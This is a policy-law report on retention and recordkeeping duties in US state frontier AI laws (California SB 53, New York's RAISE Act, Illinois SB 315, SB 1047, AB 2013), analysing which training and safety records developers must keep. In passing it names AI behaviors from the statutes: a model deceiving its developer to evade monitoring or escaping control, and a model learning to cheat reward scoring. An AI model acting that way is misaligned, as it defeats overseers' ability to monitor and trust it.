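# Recordkeeping and Retention Duties in US State Frontier AI Laws

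## The laws, the developers they cover and the records a training run leaves

State frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that share most of its wording. All three require a developer to describe publicly how it manages the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to a state agency. Each also contains a short provision on information the developer must keep. This provision matters to anyone who later needs to find out how a model came to behave as it did, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

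### The three statutes

| Law | Signed | In force | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | 19 December 2025; amended text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
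| Illinois, SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 the year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

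New York's law has two signing dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act while negotiating a substitute for it. She signed the substitute three months later, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The substitute, Senate bill 8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), repeals and replaces the original article, so older summaries describe the repealed text. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with a RAISE Act that covered developers spending over $100 million on computing and carried penalties of up to $30 million.

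Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no general effective date, but two law firms' alerts, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both give 1 January 2027. The text sets a later date of 2028 for the framework and the audit. It sets no separate date for transparency reports or incident reports, so these would begin when the Act takes effect.

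Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, which Tam (2026) describes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Congress has not overridden any of these statutes. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now proposes to let more protective state laws stand.

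### Which developers the laws reach

The three laws share their central definitions almost word for word. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Thirty thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 39 days of continuous running to reach that total. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later.

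A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started a training run intending to pass the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names among the companies that must register with New York by 1 January 2027.

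Most businesses that use AI fall outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only license, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. The rule is less clear for a company that trains another firm's model further, because the computing total includes the original run and the definition does not settle whose computing the company must count. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, and its Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

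The threshold depends on a number that outsiders cannot easily check, and California's legislature seems to have recognized this. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027 and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. For now, developers calculate the number themselves. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to record their computing assumptions and affiliate revenue in a "coverage memorandum", which is sensible but not required by statute.

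Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

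Large frontier developers have these duties and several more. They must publish a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year. The framework covers ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). Large developers must also add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of SB 53 suggests that every frontier developer must include the risk summaries in its transparency report, but the statute requires this only of large ones.

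The same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident apply to both size classes. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A critical safety incident can be the harm from a catastrophic risk, or it can be a loss of control, tampering with model weights or theft of them that causes death or injury. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased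 catastrophic risk.

### Writing, publishing, sending and keeping

These laws may require a developer to write a document, publish it, send it to an agency or keep it. A duty to do one of these does not imply the others, though summaries of the laws often fail to distinguish them.

| Document | Who must produce it | Publish? | Send to the state? | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | No | Redacted parts only, five years |
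| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Redacted parts only, five years |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | No | Yes | No such duty |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | No | Yes | No such duty |
| Ownership and contact disclosure (New York, Illinois) | Large frontier developers | No | Yes | No such duty |
| Audit report (Illinois) | An independent auditor that the large developer hires | Summary and redacted copy | Redacted copy | Yes, for longer than five years |

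None of the three laws states how long the published documents must stay on the developer's website. Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries sent to the state are exempt from public-records requests under all three laws, and the agencies may release only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

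Under the internal-use duty, developers send only a summary of each risk assessment, normally every three months, and keep the assessment itself. A model used only in-house needs no transparency report, because these laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The definition also excludes third-party access whose main purpose is development or evaluation.

The duty to keep information is by far the smallest of the four. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the redacted information for five years (the five-year redaction rule). The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois, which apply only to large frontier developers, list failures to publish, transmit and report among the violations, but not failures to keep information.

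### What a training run leaves behind

The table above includes no training records, which are the working files engineers create while building the model. These files accumulate in the order the work proceeds.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, code and often images, filters it and feeds it to the model in batches. For text, the model predicts each next fragment of a passage, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The run takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way, mainly to avoid losing the whole run to a hardware failure.

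In fine-tuning, the next stage, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, to turn a predictor of text into a usable assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. The score may come from a program that tests whether code runs, from a person, or from another model that imitates human judgments. Training makes highly scored behavior more likely. Developers often repeat or interleave the later stages, so a finished model may have a complicated training history.

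| Stage | Record | What it could tell an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data log: sources, filters and the order in which the run used them | Whether a particular book, website or laboratory protocol went into the model |
| Pretraining | Configuration: model size, learning rate, batch size, random seeds | The settings that anyone repeating the run would have to copy, and a basis for checking the 10^26 count |
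| Pretraining | Checkpoints | How the model behaved at that moment, including on tests that nobody had thought of at the time |
| Fine-tuning | Example set, with the instructions to the people or models that wrote it | Which behavior the developer set out to teach |
| Fine-tuning | Identity of the starting checkpoint | Which earlier model this one descends from |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and reward definitions | Which behavior earned a high score, whether or not anyone intended it |
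| Reinforcement learning | Transcripts of the model's attempts, with scores | Whether the model learned to cheat the scoring, and roughly when |
| All stages | Code versions | Whether a bug or an unnoticed change altered the training |
| All stages | Progress measurements and test results | What warning signs the developer could have seen |
| All stages | Decision notes: approvals, messages, engineers' logs | Who chose to change or continue the run, and why |

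Some of these files, such as a configuration of a few pages of text, cost almost nothing to store. Checkpoints are far larger. The weights of a trillion-weight model at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and the additional data needed to resume the run usually makes the checkpoint several times larger. A developer that saves a checkpoint every few hours therefore has a strong reason to delete most of them. Data logs and transcripts fall between these extremes in size, and may hold personal or copyrighted material that a company would rather not keep.

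### Four levels of reconstruction

Reconstruction means establishing afterwards how a developer trained a model. It can stop at quite different depths, and each depth calls for different records.

At a minimum, reconstructing a training run means recovering the decisions made. If a model turns out to deceive its users, an investigator might ask who approved a mid-run change to the reward definition and which test results that person had at the time. The investigator can learn this from dated decision notes and configurations, but not from a full archive of checkpoints.

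Another level covers whether the developer trained on a particular dataset and, if so, at which stage. Anyone with a complete data log can come close to answering this with a search, but someone who has only the finished weights has to infer the answer from the model's responses, which are far weaker evidence.

An auditor could test the records further by re-running part of the training. For example, the auditor could load the checkpoint from step 40,000, repeat the next thousand steps on the same data and compare the result with the developer's checkpoint from step 41,000. This requires both checkpoints, the data needed to resume the run, the exact order of the training examples, the code and the random seeds. Even then, the match may be only approximate, because thousands of processors working in parallel can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently.

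The most demanding level is to repeat the whole training run from random weights, following the recorded recipe, and check whether it produces the same model or one that behaves like it. For a frontier model, this takes more than 10^26 operations by definition, so anyone who attempted it would be training a frontier model and, under the wording of the statutes, would become a frontier developer too.

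Reaching one of these levels does not guarantee reaching the others. A perfect re-run would show that a certain recipe yields certain weights, but not why the developer chose that recipe or whether anyone on the staff had argued against it.

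## What California and New York require developers to keep

The five-year redaction rule is the only retention duty in California's SB 53 and in New York's amended RAISE Act. Neither law requires developers to document their training runs. A developer could comply fully and still be unable, two years later, to establish which data it used or which checkpoint became the released model.

### The documents each law requires

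The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 to the state's Business and Professions Code and a chapter on whistleblowers to its Labor Code. New York's RAISE Act is in sections 1420 to 1429 of the state's General Business Law. It omits the whistleblower chapter and adds a disclosure statement about ownership. Together, the two laws provide for ten kinds of document.

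| Document | California | New York | Must the developer keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | 22757.12(a) | 1421(1) | Redacted parts, five years |
| Revised framework, with reasons for a material change | 22757.12(b) | 1421(2) | Redacted parts, five years |
| Transparency report | 22757.12(c) | 1421(3) | Redacted parts, five years |
| Description and justification of each redaction | 22757.12(f) | 1421(5) | No |
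| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | 22757.12(d) | 1422(2) | No |
| Critical safety incident report | 22757.13(c) | 1422(3) | No |
| Declaration that the developer will follow a federal reporting standard instead (optional) | 22757.13(i) | 1422(9) | No |
| Notice to staff of their whistleblower rights | Labor Code 1107.1(d) | None | No |
| Updates to an employee who raises a concern anonymously, and quarterly reports to directors | Labor Code 1107.1(e) | None | No |
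| Ownership and contact disclosure statement | None | 1428 | No |

Most of the substantive requirements apply to the documents developers must publish. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten. The topics do not include training data, training methods or recordkeeping.

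Each state's short incident report form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report. Neither law requires the developer to preserve the model version, logs or training files that might explain the incident, so an investigator a year later would have to rely on what the developer chose to save.

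Risk assessments have the same gap, since no provision requires a developer to keep an internal-use assessment after sending the state the summary. California lets the developer set a reasonable schedule for these summaries, while New York's office must agree to any change from the three-month default.

Only New York's disclosure statement requires a developer to report information from several years back. Under the New York State Senate bill, a privately held developer must list current owners of 5 percent or more and anyone who held such a stake in the preceding five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The developer therefore needs five years of shareholder records to complete the form, but no records of the model's history.

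### How the five-year redaction rule works

A frontier developer may remove information from a document it publishes under the transparency section only if the removal is necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It also "shall retain the unredacted information for five years", according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). California's section 22757.12(f) imposes the same duty in the same words. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), checked on 24 October 2026, shows no change to New York's wording since April.

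The redaction rule covers only published documents, so it does not apply to incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk. An earlier version of SB 53 applied the public disclosure duty to internal-use assessments. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the switch to confidential summaries among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. That amendment also meant that a redaction rule for published material could no longer apply to these assessments.

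Both laws let a developer publish its transparency report inside a system card, the longer document in which many developers describe a new model's tests and behavior. If the developer redacts a passage in a part of the card that the law does not require, the redaction rule probably still applies, because its wording refers to redactions in the documents a developer publishes to comply, and the card is such a document. A developer could argue that the rule covers only the required contents, and neither statute settles the point.

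The rule applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. In practice it matters mainly for large developers, because a smaller developer's basic transparency report seems unlikely to contain trade secrets.

The phrase "unredacted information" may refer only to the redacted words or to the complete document as it stood before redaction. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) summarizes the Californian duty as keeping "unredacted materials", which fits the wider meaning somewhat better. New York's legislative history favors the narrower one. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* shows that the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 expressly required an unredacted copy of the whole safety and security protocol, with records and dates of every revision. The replacement dropped that language. A cautious developer would keep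 the complete document, which costs almost nothing and satisfies both readings. A developer that kept only the redacted words might later struggle to show where they had appeared, especially if its website had changed.

Neither law specifies when the five years start. Suppose a developer publishes a redacted transparency report on 1 March 2027 and withdraws the model on 1 March 2030. The developer may destroy the redacted information in March 2032 if the period starts at publication, or in March 2035 if it starts at withdrawal. Publication is the more natural starting point, because that is when the developer makes the redaction and takes on the duty. The period is harder to calculate for frameworks, because a developer must review its framework every year and may publish the same redacted passage in several successive versions. Each publication arguably starts a new five-year period for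 that passage.

The rule also does not require the developer to give the retained information to the state, tell the state where it is, or certify that it still exists. An Attorney General who wanted to read it would have to use the office's ordinary investigative powers.

### What happens to information a developer summarizes or leaves out

A hypothetical case shows how far the rule extends. A large frontier developer tests whether its new model helps people produce a dangerous pathogen. Thirty biologists hold 4,000 conversations with the model, and the safety team writes a 90-page assessment. One page records that a checkpoint from midway through training gave more dangerous answers than the finished model. The developer's transparency report describes all this in two paragraphs and blacks out the pathogen's name.

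The developer must keep the name of the pathogen for five years, but it need not keep the 90 pages, the conversations or the checkpoint. The duty arises when a developer "redacts information in a document", and a developer cannot redact something it never put in the document. Both laws require only summaries of the assessments and their results, so the legislature contemplated that developers would leave out the detail. The Assembly committee's analysis confirms that SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. The developer therefore decides how much to write, which limits what the retention duty can cover.

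This gives developers an odd incentive to write thin accounts, because they have no redaction duties if they leave sensitive details out from the start. A developer that writes a full account and redacts the sensitive parts must keep each redacted part for five years and tell the public that it has withheld something.

The rule can arguably be read more broadly when a longer version of the document exists. If a developer completes its framework, deletes three paragraphs and posts the rest without black bars, the deletion hides the text as effectively as blacking it out. The developer should not escape the duties to explain and retain by choosing a different editing method. California's statute requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports this reading.

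The argument is stronger for frameworks than for transparency reports. Both laws require a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, which most naturally means the same framework throughout. If staff follow a longer internal version than the public can read, the missing parts are either redactions, which the developer must describe and keep, or evidence that it failed to publish the framework it uses. The developer's best reply is that a framework need only describe its approach, so detailed operating manuals are separate documents. That reply is weaker in New York, where the description must be "in detail". No comparable argument applies to transparency reports, because neither law requires developers to have a full version of what the reports summarize.

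Even on the broadest reading, the rule would preserve only text that was once part of a framework or a transparency report. A redacted risk threshold might help an investigator understand why a developer released a model, which is part of the first level of reconstruction (the decisions taken). The rule would not cover data logs, reward definitions or checkpoints, because no clause requires a developer to put them in either document.

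The ban on materially false or misleading statements is a partial substitute. If the two paragraphs in the hypothetical report misled readers about the model's catastrophic risk, the developer would have broken the law whether or not it redacted anything. But proving this would probably require the 90-page assessment, which the developer may by then have lawfully deleted. The ban does give developers a reason to keep such files, because it exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer using this defense will need records of what it knew at the time.

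### Penalties for failing to keep information

A developer that destroys redacted information after two years breaks both laws, but neither attaches a penalty to that breach. California's section 22757.15 and New York's section 1427, which appears in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), penalize the same four failures. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires it to publish or transmit;
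- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the Assembly committee. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. New York's Act also includes a provision that it creates no right for private parties to sue over violations.

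New York's list of penalized acts seems hard to interpret as covering a failure to retain information, because courts often treat such specific lists as complete. The legislature also showed that it could add penalties when it wanted to. Section 1428 sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that operates without a current disclosure statement or does not correct false information in one, but there is no equivalent for a developer that discards redacted information.

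An Attorney General could still try to bring a retention failure within the listed violations by arguing that the law permits redaction on two conditions, a description and five years' retention. On that reading, a document stops being a "compliant document" once the developer destroys the redacted parts. The argument is strong when the description is missing, because the description must appear in the published version, but weak for retention. The permission to redact is in its own paragraph, which sets no conditions about later storage, and the document complied with the law when the developer published it, so a court would have to hold that destroying a file in 2029 made a document from 2027 defective.

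General business law offers a more plausible route. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General and other public prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices, which include violations of other statutes. New York's Attorney General has a similar power to act against repeated or persistent illegality in business. Both AI statutes state that their duties are cumulative with duties under other laws and that they do not limit existing remedies. California's restriction on who may sue applies to the "civil penalty described in this section", which suggests that the legislature left other remedies alone. The opposing argument is that a detailed penalty clause limited to large developers would have little effect if prosecutors could use a general statute to penalize any other violation by any developer. No court has decided the question, and New York's Act does not take effect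 until 1 January 2027.

This would also be the only route available against smaller frontier developers, because the AI statutes' own penalties for these failures apply only to large developers.

The cumulative-duties clauses also preserve ordinary evidence law. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant material, and a court can sanction it if it doesn't. That duty could cover checkpoints and data logs, which the AI statutes don't cover. But it begins only when litigation is foreseeable, and a developer may delete most of a training run's checkpoints within weeks of finishing the run, before anyone notices a problem with the model.

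### Retention promises in a published framework

A developer can create an enforceable retention duty by writing one into its framework. Both laws require a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes and penalize it for failing to do so. If a developer commits in its framework to keep the data log and 1,000 checkpoints from every frontier training run for three years, but deletes them after one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty under California's section 22757.15 or New York's section 1427 without relying on the redaction rule. The good-faith exemption would not apply, because it covers only false or misleading statements.

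A retention promise would fall under SB 53's penalty clause only if the developer's compliance framework contained or incorporated it. Anthropic calls the framework it published for SB 53 its Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary safety policy that may go beyond what the law requires. A promise made only in the older policy would not fall under the penalty clause, although a materially false statement about keeping it might still be a violation. In announcing the framework, Anthropic argued that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true of the commitments in a company's framework, but the law lets each company decide which ones to include.

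Neither law requires developers to make commitments about recordkeeping, although a retention schedule would fit under two of the ten required topics, internal governance and incident response. The penalty clause may even discourage such commitments, since breaking a specific one could lead to a fine and vaguer language would meet the same requirement.

A company can also withdraw a commitment by changing its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. The statutes do not state whether the old commitments still apply to models it has already trained. Read literally, they would let a company drop the three-year schedule, delete the files the next day and publish its explanation four weeks later. An Attorney General could object that the published framework remained in force until the company replaced it on its website. That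 seems the better view, since the law requires compliance with a published framework, but the files would already have been deleted.

California's penalty for breaking a promise to keep checkpoints may be less than the cost of storing them. If a full checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes, storing 1,000 of them at an assumed price of $10 per terabyte a month would cost $1.2 million a year, more than the state's maximum for a single violation. The comparison would change if a company used cheaper archival storage or if a court counted each deleted checkpoint as a separate violation. Data logs, configurations and decision notes are much smaller, so companies have little financial reason to break a promise to keep them.

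### California's training-data summaries

A separate California statute, AB 2013, requires developers to publish some information about training data. The Legislative Counsel's digest of SB 53 opens by describing this older law, so legislators had it before them when they passed SB 53, which added nothing on the subject. New York's RAISE Act has no provision equivalent to AB 2013.

AB 2013 applies more widely than the frontier laws because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, if the system was released on or after 1 January 2022. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers had to post documentation for existing systems by 1 January 2026, and must post it for each new or substantially modified system before Californians can use that system.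 The statute does not cover systems that a company uses only internally, systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, or defense systems available only to federal bodies.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve items. The developer must identify the data's sources or owners and state whether it bought or licensed the data and whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent. It must also give the number and type of data points, explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and state whether they include personal or aggregate consumer information. The remaining items are any cleaning or processing, the period of collection, the date the developer first used each dataset, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated from an existing set.

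These answers can be very general. Developers may give the number of data points as a broad range, and may estimate it for a dataset that keeps changing. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the statute does not define "high-level". Popular AI, in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), considers an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one of her drawings. The summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Someone checking whether a particular laboratory protocol was in the pretraining data would have the same problem, and might learn only that the data included public web pages.

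The dates of first use are the most helpful item for reconstruction, because they could show that a dataset entered the process late. They do not identify the stage at which it was used, because AB 2013 counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training and does not require a developer to separate datasets by purpose. A developer that first used a dataset in June might have used it to update the model or only to test it.

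AB 2013 contains no retention duty. A developer need not keep the datasets, the data log or the working papers behind the summary, and the statute sets no period for which the summary must stay online. To write the summary, the developer needs some internal records about its data at the time of release, though it may keep them only briefly. The five-year redaction rule does not apply because it covers only documents published under the frontier laws. Crowell & Moring notes that AB 2013 also has no provision protecting trade secrets. A developer that wants to keep details secret is therefore more likely to describe its data in broader terms than to redact the summary, in which case there is no unredacted version to keep.

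AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the state would have to enforce it through general law such as the Unfair Competition Law. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to stop enforcement and lost its request for a preliminary injunction on 5 March 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A ruling for xAI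 could stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company while its case continues, and other developers could then ask for the same relief.

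## The wider retention duties that lawmakers dropped

Before settling on the five-year redaction rule, legislators in California and New York voted for much wider retention duties. California passed them in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and New York passed them in the first version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed and then replaced. Both bills would have required a developer to keep its complete safety plan and a detailed account of its safety tests for as long as the model stayed in use and for five years afterwards. Neither covered records of model training.

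### California's SB 1047

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It contained five retention duties.

| Record | Who had to keep it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
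| Unredacted safety and security protocol, with the dates and content of revisions | Developer | While the model is available to the public or commercially, plus five years |
| Tests and results from the assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm | Developer | The same |
| Unredacted report of the annual independent audit | Developer | The same |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing | Operator of a computing cluster | Seven years |
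| Concerns that staff raise through the internal reporting process, and the responses | Developer | Seven years |

The protocol was the developer's written safety plan, which had to be in place before training began. The developer also had to keep dated revisions, so an investigator could have compared the plan in force on a given day with what the developer did that day. SB 53 does not require a developer to keep old versions of its framework, apart from any redacted passages.

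The file of staff concerns would have recorded any staff objections to releasing a model. Test results don't include those objections, though they show what the developer could have known about the model. SB 53 kept the anonymous reporting process but dropped the duty to preserve the reports made through it.

SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to keep records about some customers. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and log the IP addresses and times of each access. The operator would have had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give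 them to the Attorney General on request. These records could have helped to date a training run without relying on the developer's account, but they would not have covered the data or the code. The duty would not have applied to developers that trained on their own machines, because they were not customers of a cluster operator.

The penalties for losing records were uneven. A cluster operator faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one. A developer faced a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, but only if its violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the Attorney General's main remedy for lost test records was a court order. Developers had another reason to keep good records, because under the bill the quality of their documentation was relevant to whether they had taken reasonable care.

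In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. His objection had little to do with recordkeeping, but the veto blocked the retention duties along with the rest of the bill.

### Three New York texts

New York legislators took up most of the same duties in March 2025, when sponsors introduced A6453 in the State Assembly. Both houses passed an amended version in June, and Hochul signed it in December as S6953-B, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the article that act had added and replaced it with the text now in the General Business Law.

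| | A6453, introduced March 2025 | S6953-B, signed December 2025 | S8828, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep records | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same | All frontier developers |
| Safety plan | Whole unredacted protocol with dated revisions, for deployment plus five years | The same | Redacted information only, for five years |
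| Safety tests | Any assessment of the model, for deployment plus five years | Assessments that the Act or the protocol requires, for deployment plus five years | No duty |
| Audit report | Unredacted report of a yearly independent audit, for deployment plus five years | No audit | No audit |
| Attorney General's access | Unredacted protocol and audit report, on request | Protocol, on request, with only the redactions federal law requires | No access clause |
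| Maximum penalty for failing to keep records | 5 percent of computing costs, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | None in the Act |

The first text of the bill required an audit, but this was removed before the legislature voted. The amendment that removed it also removed the protections for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The office of Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, believed that New York's Labor Law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Some law-firm summaries from December 2025 still listed an independent audit among the signed Act's duties, but the signed text requires only an annual review by the developer itself.

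Removing the audit also weakened the other retention duties. Under A6453 an auditor could see unredacted materials and had to report any noncompliance, so an outsider might have noticed missing test records within a year. Under S6953-B an investigator would probably have been the first person to look for them, after something had gone wrong.

Legislators also made smaller cuts to the first text. A6453 required a developer to keep records of "any assessment" of the model, which would include a researcher's informal tests. S6953-B limited this to assessments that the Act or the developer's own protocol required. It also dropped A6453's requirement that large developers report their total computing costs to the Attorney General every year. Those reports would have given the state a figure for checking a developer's claim to fall below the threshold.

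Penalties for retention failures changed the most. S6953-B penalized any violation of its transparency section, which included the retention duties, so a developer that deleted its test records could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation. The limit in A6453 rose with spending on computing and exceeded $10 million for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. S8828 then removed the penalty for retention failures.

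### How long "deployed plus five years" would last

The signed New York text gave the five-year retention period a clear starting point, which the current rule lacks. If a developer released a model on 1 March 2027 and withdrew it on 1 March 2030, it would have had to keep the protocol and the test records until March 2035.

The retention period would also have covered models that never reached the public. S6953-B defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A model that a company used only to write its own software would have counted as deployed, so the company would have had to keep the model's test records. The amended Act's narrower definition excludes such models.

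SB 1047 would have required a developer to test a model and record the tests before putting it to practical use, including inside the company. But the retention period ran for as long as the model was available commercially or to the public, plus five years, so it had no obvious start or end for a model used only in-house.

A retention period tied to deployment could last forever if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can copy them and the model arguably remains available. Storing a protocol and a set of test files indefinitely costs little, but storing checkpoints that long would be expensive.

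S6953-B also provided that if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the buyer became the large developer and took on the Act's duties. The amended Act has no equivalent clause, so it does not specify who must keep the redacted information after a sale.

### What a repeatable test would have preserved

SB 1047 and both earlier New York texts would have required developers to keep information on the specific tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". To repeat a safety test, an outsider needs the tasks or questions, the instructions to the testers, the scoring rules, the number of attempts, and the model's settings and tools.

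In the earlier example of the pathogen test, the developer would have had to keep the tasks, the instructions to the biologists, the scoring method and the results. The simplest way to comply would have been to keep the 90-page assessment, if it contained all of these. It is less clear whether the developer would also have had to keep the biologists' 4,000 conversations with the model. They are the evidence behind the scores, and "test results" could include them, but another team could repeat the procedure without them.

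If the protocol required testing the mid-training checkpoint that gave more dangerous answers, the developer would have had to keep the written record of that test. It could still have deleted the checkpoint, because none of these texts required a developer to keep any version of the model. An investigator could then have read that the checkpoint behaved worse but could not have examined it.

The same limit applied to the finished model. If the developer withdrew it and deleted its weights two years later, an outsider could repeat the test on another model and judge whether the method was sound, but could not check the reported result. Even while the model was on sale, the public version might differ from the tested one, since developers often test a model with its safeguards switched off.

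Test records describe what a model did at one moment. They leave out the training data, the reward definitions, the order of the examples and any changes engineers made during the training run. Similarly, another laboratory can use a crash-test report to repeat the crash, but the report doesn't describe how the factory built the car.

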